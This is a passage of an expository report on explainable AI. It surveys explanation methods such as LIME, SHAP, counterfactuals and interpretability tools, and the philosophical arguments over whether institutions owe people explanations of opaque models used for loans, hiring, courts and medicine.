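# Whether opaque machine-learning models must be explained for fairness, recourse and safety, and what makes an explanation good

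## Opaque models, kinds of explanation, and what explanations are for

Explainable artificial intelligence is research that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people. A machine-learning model is a mathematical function. Developers choose its general design and a training procedure, which uses data to set the model's internal numbers, or parameters, of which there may be billions. Banks use such models to score loan applicants, and courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Many of these models are opaque, meaning that people cannot follow how they turn an input into an output. Researchers, lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether anyone may use an opaque model on people without explaining it, and about what a good explanation would contain.

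Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, describe a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year, has $4,000 in a current account and applies to a bank for a loan. An automated system turns her down. She asks why, and a regulator or the engineer who maintains the system may ask too, but no single answer will suit all three.

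The applicant wants to know what counted against her and whether she can change it. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, suggests that the regulator of such a system will ask whether the model has learned to treat a foreign place of birth as a sign of risk. One applicant's refusal letter cannot answer that. Regulators may also want documents that prove compliance with the law, and *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) expects far heavier demands on credit scoring than on targeted advertising. The engineer needs to know which variables inside the model link input to output, because she has to change them if the regulator objects. Zednik observes that only the engineer really has to look inside the model. The others need to know which facts about the world, such as incomes, birthplaces and repayments, the model has learned to track. Needs differ even within the bank. A clerk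 must know the format for entering a date of birth, and a loan officer must know that a score of 0.794 means high risk.

Their interests can also conflict. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, note that a lender may fear an applicant who understands the system well enough to game it. The fear has some basis, since Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, points out that American borrowers can improve their debt ratio, one component of their credit score, by asking for higher credit limits and spending as before, which makes them no more able to repay.

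### Where opacity comes from

Some models are opaque because their owners keep them secret. The usual example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use in parole and bail decisions. Rudin (2018) notes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that its risk score ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and that many judges may not know this. Publishing such a model would make it transparent, at least if its formula is simple.

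Lack of expertise has a similar effect on the person who lacks it. Jenna Burrell called this technical illiteracy in a widely cited 2016 paper. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), which applies Burrell's scheme to soldiers and their equipment, adds that people can face practical limits without being technically illiterate. The remedy for lack of expertise is a plainer explanation, or an expert who helps the applicant understand.

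Complexity is harder to deal with, because publishing the model or teaching people statistics does little to help. The engineers who build a neural network can usually read all its parameters, but Zednik remarks that they are often the first to ask for an explanation. The parameters interact, so a person can know each value without knowing what they do together, and what the network has learned may not correspond to any single parameter.

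Zednik, following the philosopher Paul Humphreys, holds that opacity is always relative to someone. A system is opaque to a person who does not know the elements that would explain its behaviour. That is surely right, but by this definition almost every model is opaque to somebody. Here, an opaque model is one that people cannot follow because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. A model that a trained person can fully follow does not count as opaque, though an applicant may still need help understanding it.

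### Interpretable models and explanations after the fact

The bank could have used a points score, giving set points for income and savings and refusing anyone below a certain total. The applicant could then redo the sum herself. Such a model is interpretable, meaning that it is simple enough for a person to follow in full. Lipton's strictest test is whether someone can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Passing this test depends more on a model's size than on its type, and Lipton argues that a very long list of rules or a very deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

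Alternatively, the bank can keep its opaque model and use a second method to explain the output afterwards, which is called a post-hoc explanation. Unlike the points score, a post-hoc explanation may lack faithfulness, which is how accurately it describes what produced the output. An unfaithful explanation can still sound convincing. Rudin gives an example from criminal justice. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history alone. Because both correlate with race in the data, a rule that mentions race could match the model's predictions fairly well, and a defendant who read the rule would wrongly believe that the model uses race.

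Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers a single output, such as one refusal, while a global explanation describes how the model behaves in general. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, recommend local explanations for people who act on outputs or are affected by them, and global ones for developers and auditors. Neither can replace the other. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that a model may perform equally well for every demographic group while one individual still has a valid complaint of discrimination, and that a model can harm a group without harming every member.

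Authors do not agree on what "interpretability" and "explainability" mean. Lipton found in 2016 that "interpretability" had no agreed technical meaning, although many papers claimed their models had it. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) describes continuing confusion and proposes a scheme in which every neural network is explainable. They argue that a complex explanation is harder to understand but is still an explanation, and that to interpret is to turn one explanation into another that people understand better. Tomsett and colleagues use "explainability" for what a system can supply and "interpretability" for what a person can take from it and use. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Leblanc, 2023) ties interpretability to a person's capacity to understand a model from the model alone, and reserves explainability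 for methods that reveal what is hidden. Dhar and colleagues choose not to distinguish the terms.

This report's usage is close to Rudin's and Leblanc's. "Interpretable" describes only models that a person can follow in full, and an "explanation" is whatever a separate method produces about an opaque model. The one exception is the field of mechanistic interpretability, which keeps its name although the networks it studies are opaque.

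### The main kinds of explanation

A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed one such method, LIME, in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME makes many altered copies of one input, records the model's output for each, and fits a weighted sum to the results, with the copies nearest the original counting most. If a model has diagnosed flu, the weights may show sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

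*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposes SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players. SHAP takes the difference between the model's output for one person and its average output, and divides that difference among the inputs. If the bank's average risk score were 0.300 and the applicant's 0.794, the amounts assigned to her age, income and balance would add up to 0.494.

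A saliency map, or heatmap, is a picture that shows a feature attribution for an image. Zednik describes a version that works backwards through a neural network from the output, layer by layer, and assigns each pixel a share of the responsibility for that output. The map highlights the pixels with the largest shares, which may trace the digit itself if the image is a handwritten 2.

An anchor is a short rule that nearly guarantees the model's output, whatever the rest of the input contains. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an early paper on anchors, gives a rule whose only condition is that education is no higher than high school. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) gives a four-word anchor for a favourable restaurant review. When all four words appear, the model returns the same output with a probability of 0.97, and the rule covers about 12 per cent of cases.

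A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have had to differ for the output to change. In an example from Günther and colleagues, a bank tells a loan applicant to raise her balance from $4,000 to $14,000 if she wants the loan. Software finds such explanations by searching for a similar input that gets the other decision.

Unlike a loan model, many language models write out reasoning before they answer. Readers can use this text, called the chain of thought, as an account of how the model reached its answer. The same model writes both the reasoning and the answer, so no separate explanation method is involved.

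Researchers can also inspect activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally as it processes an input. A probe is a small classifier that tests whether the activations carry particular information. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activations into a large set of candidate features, only a few of which are active at once. Circuit tracing follows the influence of one part of the network on another. Dhar and colleagues regard sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing as tools for developers, and count decision subjects, the people a model makes decisions about, among the natural users of counterfactuals.

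### What explanations are for

Huang and Grote sort the purposes of explanation into justification, recourse and contesting. Justification is the case for using a model at all, owed to everyone subject to its decisions. The case is partly epistemic, since the model must predict repayment reliably. It is also partly moral, including whether the bank may consider the facts the model uses and whether the model predicts the quantity that matters. Huang and Grote assign this work to experts, who test and monitor the model, and hold that the public is entitled to an assurance that competent people have done so. The burden of proof lies with the developers and the bank.

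Recourse is a person's ability to get a better decision about themselves in future by changing something about their situation. A rejected job applicant has recourse if they learn that one more internship would have led to an interview, but not if they learn that being three years younger would have. Recourse presupposes a cooperative setting, in which the applicant accepts the decision as sound and asks only how to meet its criteria.

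To contest a decision is to demand that someone review or reverse it because it was wrong or improper. Contesting therefore concerns a past decision, and the two sides are adversaries, since a bank may prefer that nobody discover its mistake. Huang and Grote hold that contesting requires only information showing a serious possibility of error, enough to trigger a review. This information need not be an explanation, and their example of a mortgage applicant whose lender has the wrong figures for her debts shows why the difference matters. A counterfactual explanation that happened to mention her debts would expose the error, because she would see that she already met the condition, but one about some other feature would not.

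The facts that help someone seek recourse rarely help them contest a decision. An applicant who alleges discrimination needs to know whether the decision would have changed if her race or sex had been different, which she cannot change at will. Advice about recourse is useful only if it concerns things she can change. Huang and Grote conclude that no single counterfactual can be expected to serve both purposes.

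They do not claim the list is complete, and it should also include safety, which means finding dangerous behaviour before it does harm. Safety overlaps with justification, since nobody can defend using a model they know to be dangerous, but the two need evidence from different sources. Tomsett and colleagues separate safety testers, who examine outputs a system might produce in future, from auditors and forensic investigators, who examine outputs it has already produced. A good track record may contain no trace of the failure a tester is looking for. Zednik retells a well-known story, probably apocryphal, about a network trained to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones. All the friendly tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the enemy tanks under cloud, and the network had learned to distinguish the weather instead. It would have passed any test on photographs taken on the same days.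 A heatmap highlighting the clouds would probably have revealed the problem before the network was used in combat.

### Necessary, sufficient or useful

People often conflate the claims that explanation is necessary, sufficient or merely useful for fairness, recourse or safety, but these claims need different evidence.

Leblanc quotes the researchers Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman, who hold that people cannot check a model for discrimination against minorities without knowing how it works. Huang and Grote report a contrary view about reliability, that good performance on new cases justifies trust in a model whether or not anyone understands how it works. One well-documented model whose reliability people had established without any explanation would show that explanations are not necessary for establishing reliability. It would not settle whether a refused applicant can contest a decision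 without an explanation.

Leblanc argues that even an interpretable model's transparency is not enough to establish that it is fair. A bank can leave sex and race out of its formula while other inputs that seem harmless together carry the same information. Someone who follows every step of the formula can see how it handles those inputs, but cannot certify that it is fair without statistics on outcomes for each group. Leblanc writes that interpretability yields "clarity, not a guarantee". Huang and Grote are also wary of treating counterfactual explanations as an easy remedy that can stand alone.

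The claim that explanations are useful is more modest and easier to defend. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed that people inspect explained predictions as well as accuracy scores. Some critics whom Huang and Grote cite regard explanation as a sanity check at best, and think that cleaner data, or software that flags unfamiliar inputs, deals with the same failures more efficiently. Settling the matter would require comparing the failures people catch using explanations with those they catch by other means for the same effort. In the mortgage case, Huang and Grote think the lender should instead ask the applicant to confirm the figures on file, correct any errors, and run the application again.

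## Philosophical arguments over whether explanations are owed

An explanation can be useful without anyone having a duty to give it. Conversely, loan applicants might have a right to an explanation of a lender's model even if letting them check the figures on file would do them more good. Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) gives the best-known argument for such a right, and much of the later debate responds to it.

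### Informed self-advocacy

Vredenburgh takes her account of rights from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. On this account, a right limits decision-makers' discretion. A proposed limit must protect a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and impose only burdens that nobody affected could reasonably reject.

This interest is informed self-advocacy, a group of three abilities people need to look after themselves within an institution. The first, which Vredenburgh calls representation, is the ability to tell rule-makers what they want and value. The second is agency, the ability to plan over months or years to meet the rules, for example by gaining the qualifications for a job. The third is accountability, the ability to make decision-makers answer for mistakes and unfairness. Agency is close to what this report calls recourse, and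 accountability is close to what it calls contesting. These two abilities depend on each other, since it makes little sense to spend years qualifying for something if nobody will correct a mistaken refusal.

Her next premise restricts the argument to institutions that are hierarchical and non-voluntary. In a hierarchy, some people have authority over others, and knowledge of the rules is spread across many offices. An institution is non-voluntary if people cannot avoid its power, or if it distributes goods to which justice requires fair access, which may include credit. She argues that such institutions are legitimate and fair only if the people under them can advocate for themselves. A state may not punish people who had no chance to conform to its laws, and a competition for jobs is unfair if only some competitors can find out the criteria.

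People can't exercise any of these three abilities when the rules are hidden. Vredenburgh's main example is Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who is executed without learning the charge against him. She also describes IMPACT, a model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to identify poorly performing teachers. Some teachers lost their jobs partly because of its scores and could find nobody to explain why. The model was complex and secret, but her argument applies equally to a bureaucracy staffed entirely by people, which can also leave those it affects without an explanation.

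The institution owes an explanation in terms of its rules. For representation and accountability, this must be a normative explanation, which states the rule and the main reasons for having or applying it. For example, when the American communications regulator invited public comments on repealing net neutrality in 2017, most citizens could not have given a useful answer if it had merely asked whether internet providers should treat all data equally. For agency, people need a causal explanation, which describes what generally brings about the result that the rule rewards, for example what makes borrowers repay. Unlike a counterfactual explanation, it concerns borrowers in general rather than the model's treatment of one applicant. Vredenburgh thinks it also discourages gaming, since people who follow it will acquire the traits that cause repayment and not just the signs of them.

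### The Behm case

An obvious objection is that people can hold institutions to account with evidence alone. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs for which he was qualified, and every employer rejected him. All the applications included a personality test, and a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder about eighteen months before, although his employers since then had not complained about his behaviour. Nobody explained the rejections to him, but the test result his friend passed on was enough for his father, a retired lawyer, to complain to the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that the companies were discriminating by using the tests.

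Vredenburgh replies that most people in Behm's position do not have a lawyer for a father, and would not have complained. It takes expertise to see that a piece of information is an objectionable basis for a decision. Some employers, for instance, use credit scores as a sign of trustworthiness. An applicant who learns that she was rejected for a job because of her credit score is unlikely to know what the employer took the score to indicate, or that it is probably a poor indicator. To contest the decision, she needs a normative explanation, which gives the employer's reason for using the score.

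This shows that evidence is often useless to a layperson, but not that an explanation is the only remedy. The other applicants lack a lawyer, and Vredenburgh wants institutions to provide free experts and advocates. She imagines many people like Behm reporting their rejections to one advocate, who looks for a pattern. That advocate could discover that the tests exclude people with a psychiatric diagnosis before any employer had explained anything. The explanation would matter afterwards, when the employers had to defend the tests. Behm's case therefore better supports a duty to give reasons once there are grounds for suspicion than a duty to explain every rejection. Vredenburgh concedes much of this in a footnote, saying that the case does not show that most decisions in the labour market require an explanation.

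### What the right would cost

The last test is the burden on decision-makers, which poses a dilemma for Vredenburgh. An explanation helps only if it is both true and intelligible. A simple one may omit what mattered, while a detailed one may be too hard to use, and tailoring an explanation to every recipient would burden decision-makers too much. She proposes a general description of the rules, along with the experts whom people can consult for free.

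A general description of an algorithm can be enough for people to correct its mistakes. To detect welfare overpayments, the Australian government used an algorithm that assumed people earned their yearly income in equal fortnightly amounts. Many claimants had seasonal or irregular work and received demands for money they did not owe. Once campaigners publicised the method, claimants could correct the mistakes without knowing the details of how the algorithm had handled their own case. A pilot scheme in Indiana that automated welfare decisions shows most clearly why experts are needed. Claimants received notices that read "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which signature was missing.

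Unlike the Australian method, a neural network's method is too complex to state in a sentence, so Vredenburgh relies on techniques that build a simpler model to imitate the network and then check whether the two agree on new inputs. She accepts that false explanations are useless or harmful, and that some processes may allow only very abstract and somewhat inaccurate descriptions. How much explanation the right requires then depends on the stakes. When an institution imposes serious harms, such as punishments, or distributes entitlements, the right forbids opaque procedures that leave people no opportunity to learn how to conform. When it distributes benefits, such as jobs, a looser explanation may be enough, provided that all competitors are equally able to use it.

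So in the most serious cases the right to explanation amounts to a ban on some opaque models. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how much accuracy an institution loses by switching to an interpretable model, which is an empirical question. The argument also gives little support for requiring explanations on safety grounds, since people cannot advocate for themselves against a failure that nobody has discovered yet. Vredenburgh does not claim that explanations are sufficient, either. If the state refuses someone a benefit and there is no appeals process, knowing the reason will not get the decision overturned.

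### Other grounds for the right

Several authors think self-advocacy alone cannot establish the right. According to Huang and Grote, both Grant and colleagues (2025) and Dishaw (2025) look for a more basic foundation, while Seth Lazar adds a complementary one. As the research group MINT summarises Lazar's view, those who govern must exercise their power in a way that many people can know about and, if need be, challenge. Opaque computer systems may make that impossible.

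Lazar's publicity requirement fills a gap in Vredenburgh's argument. A citizen whom the welfare office has treated well has no complaint, but she still has a stake in how the office uses its power over others. The requirement therefore bears on justification, but it is less clear that it calls for explanations of individual outputs. The public could know and challenge a policy, the choice of data and the error rate without understanding how the model reached any one decision.

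Huang and Grote treat justification as concerning the model as a whole, and cite Dishaw for the opposing view that justifying an algorithmic decision requires conveying the reasons for that particular decision. Meeting this standard would give individuals the reasons for the decisions made about them, which reports on average performance don't contain. But nobody could meet it for a model whose reasons can't be established, so its defenders would have to accept that such models are unfit for consequential decisions.

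### Pursuing the aims directly

In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) doubts that opacity is a problem in itself. She argues that people want interpretable models for other ends, such as having good grounds for believing the outputs or preventing discrimination, and that they should look for the best means to those ends. In her view, people who speak of an interpretability problem mistake one possible solution for the problem. She adds that "interpretability" has no precise meaning for algorithms, so nobody can say whether a given technique has achieved it.

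Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, examines how Krishnan applies this to particular aims. To address discrimination, she recommends measuring a model's outcomes and studying its training data, and counts interpretability as "one tool among many". To decide what to believe when a model and a person both give a judgement, she thinks it is enough to know which indicators each of them uses. If a doctor and a model reach the same diagnosis from different indicators, they are independent sources, and their agreement should raise our confidence in the diagnosis. If they use the same indicators, their agreement suggests that the doctor is reading the data properly, but it is not fully independent evidence for the diagnosis.

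Buijsman largely accepts Krishnan's point about discrimination, but doubts that fairness measures will catch every problem. He is less satisfied with her treatment of disagreement. When a doctor and a model draw opposite conclusions from the same indicators, a list of those indicators does not show which one is wrong. If two doctors disagreed, we would ask each for their reasons. Krishnan also proposes to find a model's indicators by testing what it responds to, without tracing its steps. But an account of which inputs an opaque model responds to is already a post-hoc explanation in this report's sense, so her proposal does more to remove the need for interpretable models than the need for explanations.

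The same is true of recourse. The direct way to help a refused applicant is to tell her what to change, and if the model is opaque, that requires a counterfactual explanation. Krishnan's strategy works better for contesting a decision, at least when the error is in the data, because the applicant can check her own figures. It works best for justification, where people need measurements on a whole population.

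### Medicines and track records

Alex John London defends the use of opaque models in medicine by comparing them with drugs. As Buijsman reports, London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that the workings of lithium, a mood stabiliser in use for half a century, are still uncertain. Doctors were right to prescribe both drugs because there was evidence that they helped. London also cites treatments that harmed patients because doctors had relied on a false theory that predicted success. He concludes that people should choose algorithms by their tested performance, not by how well anyone understands them.

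Buijsman objects that explaining a drug is different from explaining a decision. A doctor who cannot explain how lithium works can still explain why she prescribed it, for instance because it has helped patients with similar symptoms. A model that recommends treatments takes over part of the doctor's job, and we expect someone to explain the doctor's choices. The failed treatments that London cites even weaken his argument to some extent, since they are cases in which it mattered what a decision was based on.

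The comparison also fails for many decisions outside medicine. A doctor who prescribes lithium can see whether it helps the patient and stop if it doesn't. A bank that refuses a loan does not learn whether the applicant would have repaid it, so its records don't show which refusals were mistaken. London's argument works for justification where institutions can observe the results, but it weakens as the results become harder to observe.

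Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma base the appeal to performance on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a sufficiently reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can give reasons. On this view, a doctor can justifiably believe a reliable model's diagnosis without knowing how the model reached it. Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanation methods cannot remove opacity. Suppose a second program produces a heatmap showing what an opaque model used. The doctor needs grounds for believing the heatmap, and if these must come from understanding the second program, she may need a third program to explain it, and so on without end.

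Buijsman answers that explanation programs are generally not opaque themselves, so the regress could only concern whether their explanations are faithful. That is a serious question for methods such as LIME, which approximate the model, but not for counterfactual explanations, which correctly report that a certain change in the input changes the output. Anyone can verify this by making the change and running the model again. He says the same of heatmaps, but less convincingly, because rerunning the model does not confirm that a highlighted region was what mattered. Still, the regress was supposed to affect every method, so one method that people can check directly is enough to stop it.

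Huang and Grote explain the basis for the claim that reliability is enough. Developers measure a model's errors on cases they have set aside and use the result to estimate its errors in use. The estimate is good if there are enough test cases and they come from the same probability distribution as the cases in use. Under those conditions, the estimate doesn't depend on whether anyone understands the model.

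In practice the conditions often fail. Populations change, and a model may have learned from an accident of its training data, as the network in the story about the tanks had. Reliabilists can recommend more testing, and software that flags unfamiliar inputs. Buijsman replies that such software cannot tell which unfamiliar cases a model handles sensibly and which it gets badly wrong. Someone who knew what the model was responding to might be able to, although he admits that whether explanations make people better at spotting mistakes is partly an empirical question. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, takes a middle position for medicine. He regards opacity as a problem to the extent that it threatens a model's ability to generalise or the quality of clinicians' decisions when they use it.

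A model's good overall record is also weak evidence that it was right about a particular applicant, which is what someone contesting a refusal wants to know. Suppose that a model is right about 95 per cent of applicants, and that recent immigrants make up 4 per cent of them. It could still be wrong about half of the immigrants if it was wrong about only 3 per cent or so of everyone else. A bank can measure its errors for immigrants separately, but each applicant belongs to many groups, and smaller groups have fewer past cases to count. Epistemologists call a version of this difficulty the generality problem. Whether a process counts as reliable depends on how broadly it is described, and reliabilism does not by itself settle which description to use.

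Rare failures make safety hard to establish by testing. If a system passes *n* independent tests without failing, a tester can be 95 per cent confident only that it fails less often than about 3 times in *n*. After 3,000 such tests, the failure rate could still be about one in a thousand, which is far too high for a system that people use a million times a day. This bound also holds only while the conditions of use match those of the tests. Reliabilism is therefore a plausible account of when a well-tested model is fit for general use in stable conditions, but a much weaker account of what to say to a particular person or how to find a danger that has not yet appeared.

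### Review by institutions

In *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Da Silva (2023) defends the use of opaque medical AI, at least where the risks are lower. He argues that institutions already know how to supervise treatments nobody fully understands, so his case does not rest on a track record alone. He is arguing against Jocelyn Maclure, who holds that an organisation whose decisions affect people's vital interests owes them reasons they can assess publicly, and that it cannot supply any if its model is inexplicable.

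Da Silva replies by describing how a medical tool reaches patients. Ethics boards approve the trials, regulators assess safety and efficacy, public health systems may study costs and benefits before paying for the tool, and professional guidelines govern how doctors use it. Each stage provides reasons for or against using the tool that don't depend on knowing how it works. He holds that public justification has never required more than such reasons from medicine. He admits that the present system has gaps, and elsewhere he and his co-authors have called for stricter review before sale and regular independent audits afterwards.

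Da Silva tests his position on an imaginary tool that has performed well in diverse populations, continues to do so on new kinds of data, and produces better long-term results than the average healthcare provider. A SHAP analysis then gives an odd account of which inputs drive its recommendations. He would investigate further but keep the tool on the market. That seems right if the evidence is as good as he stipulates. When the evidence is less complete, as it usually is, an odd explanation is one of the few signs that something may be wrong.

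His argument about justification depends on institutions that other fields may lack. No regulator runs randomised trials of a hiring test before employers buy it. An applicant also cannot refuse a bank's assessment the way a patient can usually refuse a treatment. The reviewers assess the tool rather than its individual outputs, so someone who believes its output about her is wrong still needs another way to object.

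### Justifiability in place of explainability

Scott Robbins applies the demand for explanation to the decision rather than the decision-maker. He observes that we do not expect people to be explicable in general, only to account for actions that can seriously affect others. Buijsman reports that Robbins then argues that explainable machine learning would be pointless in exactly those cases, because an explanation helps only if somebody can tell acceptable considerations from unacceptable ones. If we know which considerations are acceptable, we can write them into an ordinary program instead of using machine learning.

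The conclusion does not follow, because people can often recognise what they cannot define. Buijsman notes that we can tell whether someone drives well, and for the right reasons, without being able to write down how to drive. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu add in *Justifiability and AI* (2026) that we can know the right considerations without knowing how to weigh them. A law school might agree to consider only college grades and an admission test, and still need a model to find the combination that best identifies talented students.

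Babic and colleagues nevertheless agree with Robbins that the decision is what needs defending. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. A man who gives blood to get a free test for an infection has a motivating reason but not a good normative one, since he could see his doctor without putting other patients at risk. They argue that post-hoc explanation methods are supposed to reveal the motivating reasons behind an output but fail to, because they only fit a simpler model to it afterwards. In their view, people should instead demand a justification in normative reasons. An appeal court reviewing a trial likewise asks whether the judge's stated reasons are sound, and does not try to discover what moved the judge.

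Babic and colleagues' main example is Tom, who is low in a queue for a kidney. A justification would refer to his need, his chance of surviving the operation, and perhaps a principle that race must play no part. They imagine a queue of a hundred patients in which the first fifty places go to White patients in their fifties who are in poor health, and the last fifty to Black patients in their twenties who are in good health. Tom, who is Black, is 57th. This order would be hard to justify, and one can see that without knowing how the algorithm works. They want humans to do this moral reasoning. They suggest that institutions should offer justifications mainly for sensitive decisions and scarce resources, and in less serious cases only to people who apply for them.

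Vredenburgh also asks for normative reasons, so the remaining disagreement is whether the stated reasons must match what the institution actually did. Vredenburgh requires at least an approximate match, since an applicant who plans around a false rule will fail again. Babic and colleagues ask only that the reasons be good ones, which is the weakest point of their proposal. A bank could give every refused applicant a respectable reason while holding women to a higher standard than men. Comparing outcomes might expose the pattern, but it would not tell any one woman whether it had affected her. The legal analogy has the same limit, since Babic and colleagues concede that an appeal court would want to know if the judge had taken a bribe.

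Another example from Babic and colleagues counts against them. They imagine a transparent algorithm for allocating organs that is fair except that it lowers the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. Patients who understood it would trust it less, which Babic and colleagues take to show that understanding is not sufficient for trust. But the patients would be right to trust it less, and they would have discovered the defect by learning how the algorithm worked. Few people would have thought to compare outcomes by colour of car. Justifiability is a good standard for whether a decision was acceptable, so it is useful for justifying decisions and for some ways of contesting them, but it does not replace the search for faults that nobody has thought of.

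### The double standard

Many of these arguments rest on the idea that human reasoning is opaque too. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that asking for more transparency from algorithms than from people is a double standard. In a separate paper, *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli puts humans in the same class as the most complex neural networks. Scientists may be able to describe either system precisely, down to its smallest parts, but that description would not explain how the system reaches a conclusion.

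Zerilli argues that we get by with explaining people's actions through their beliefs and desires. For example, we might say that a judge gave a lenient sentence because she believed the offender was remorseful and she wanted to rehabilitate him. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of interpreting behaviour the intentional stance, and also applies it to machines. The easiest way to predict a chess computer's moves is to treat it as a player who knows the rules and wants to win. Zerilli concludes that an explanation of roughly this form is often enough to assess whether an automated decision is justified, as long as it also tracks the system's behaviour. He grants that some situations need a deeper explanation.

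Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh disagree and defend a double standard, holding that some situations call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. There are good reasons for their view. A loan officer who gives a reason can answer further questions about it, and her manager can hold her to it in the next case. When a separate method explains a network, the explanation does not constrain what the network does in later cases. Somebody has to test whether the explanation matches the network's behaviour, and Zerilli's own condition makes that test essential.

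Scale also matters, because an applicant who meets a prejudiced loan officer can try another branch, but if every branch uses the same model, she will meet the same mistake everywhere. Vredenburgh similarly says that personalised explanations matter less where banks must use several scoring models. She also thinks it is easier to explain an algorithm's decisions than a person's, and infers that the requirements on algorithms should be at least as strict as those on people.

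As Da Silva describes it, Maclure argues for holding opaque models to a stricter standard than people because courts, appeals and administrative reviews make up for the gaps in any one person's reasoning, and the models have nothing comparable. Da Silva answers that the same bodies can review decisions about models. They can, but this takes legislation and money, and until it happens, decisions made by models will lack the checks that human decisions have.

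The comparison with people defeats one demand, that a model's owner give a complete causal account of each output, because no human decision-maker could give such an account of their own decisions. It does not show that a less complete account is enough, because one can also remove a double standard by asking more of people. The comparison also has little bearing on safety, where the aim is to prevent harm rather than to treat humans and machines alike.

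### Institutions and laypeople

Other critics object to a right to have algorithmic decisions explained because of what it would require of institutions. Huang and Grote report that Taylor (2024) and Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) think it would require far more transparency than service industries, public policy or even the best scientific practice now provide. If so, we must either change what the right entitles people to or give it up. Otherwise we burden institutions that use algorithms with duties that others don't have, and may distort how people design institutions. According to MINT's summary of their 2025 paper, Karlan and Kugelberg accept that explanations sometimes serve important purposes, but argue that a general right to them is often unnecessary, impossible to fulfil or misdirected.

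Vredenburgh answers that institutions already bear such duties. British guidance on workplace discipline, for example, tells employers to have clear rules and to record the reasons for their actions. This is good evidence that institutions can give general reasons without excessive burden, but not that a bank could do the same when faithfully explaining each output of a neural network. The institutional objection is therefore stronger against a right to have particular outputs explained than against the modest right she ends up defending. It is weakest against a right to contest decisions, since a right of appeal already commits an institution to looking at the individual case.

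Taylor also doubts that the available explanations are good enough to be worth having, because they may be insensitive to context or miss the factors that made the difference. Grote and Paulo (2025), as Huang and Grote summarise them, argue that interpreting an algorithmic explanation correctly takes both statistical literacy and knowledge of the field, and that one cannot assume laypeople have either.

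Grote and Paulo's objection is most persuasive for feature attributions, because few loan applicants would know what to do with a list of weights. Counterfactual explanations are easier to understand. Huang and Grote cite psychological research suggesting that children learn to reason about how past events could have gone differently between the ages of five and twelve. But an applicant can understand "you would have got the loan with $5,000 more income" and still not know whether the bank was entitled to use income in that way. To find out, the applicant needs someone like the caseworkers that Indiana took away. The objection therefore applies to explanations for people who seek recourse or contest decisions without help, but not to those that engineers and auditors use to look for faults.

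## Philosophical accounts of a good explanation

A bank that accepts a duty to explain its refusals still has to decide what to include in the letter. Philosophers of science have argued about what explanations are since Carl Hempel's work in the 1940s, and Räz (2024) reports in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* that they have never agreed on a theory. The main theories differ over what would explain why the bank refused the applicant with $4,000 in her account.

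### Laws, causes and mechanisms

Hempel and Paul Oppenheim held in 1948 that to explain an event is to deduce it from true premises, at least one of which is a general law. If the bank used a points score, the deduction would be short. The bank refuses all applicants who score below a certain total, she scored below it, and so the bank refused her. An opaque network also allows a deduction, because its parameters and her data together fix the output. Nobody could follow all the steps, but the definition does not require anyone to. An anchor would not meet the definition, because a rule that holds in 97 per cent of cases does not entail the output in any particular case.

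A bank's rule is less clearly a law. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, contrast the law that gases expand when heated under constant pressure with the statement that every member of a certain school board in 1964 was bald, which could be true only by coincidence. The bank's rule falls between the two because it covers future applicants, but the bank could change it at any time.

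A more serious problem is that one can deduce a cause from its effect without explaining the cause. For example, one can deduce from the rule and the refusal that the applicant scored below the required total, but the refusal does not explain her score.

Many philosophers therefore hold that an explanation must cite causes. In James Woodward's version, one thing causes another if changing only the first would change the second, across a variety of circumstances. The bank can test its model this way by changing only her balance, to $14,000. If the decision changes, her low balance was a cause of the refusal. Race would fail the test in Rudin's rearrest example, because the model never receives it as an input. A feature attribution explains the refusal only if its numbers reflect how the decision changes when the inputs are changed.

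The test is harder to apply to changes in the applicant's life. *Causal Explanations and XAI* (2022) requires a counterfactual explanation to specify which other facts stay fixed and which may change in response. In a numerical example, a value of 75,000 rather than 85,000 explains a negative outcome if a second quantity stays at 2,500 and a third may change. If the first value is income, the third might be savings, which tend to rise with income. An applicant might then need a smaller raise than a calculation that holds her savings fixed would suggest.

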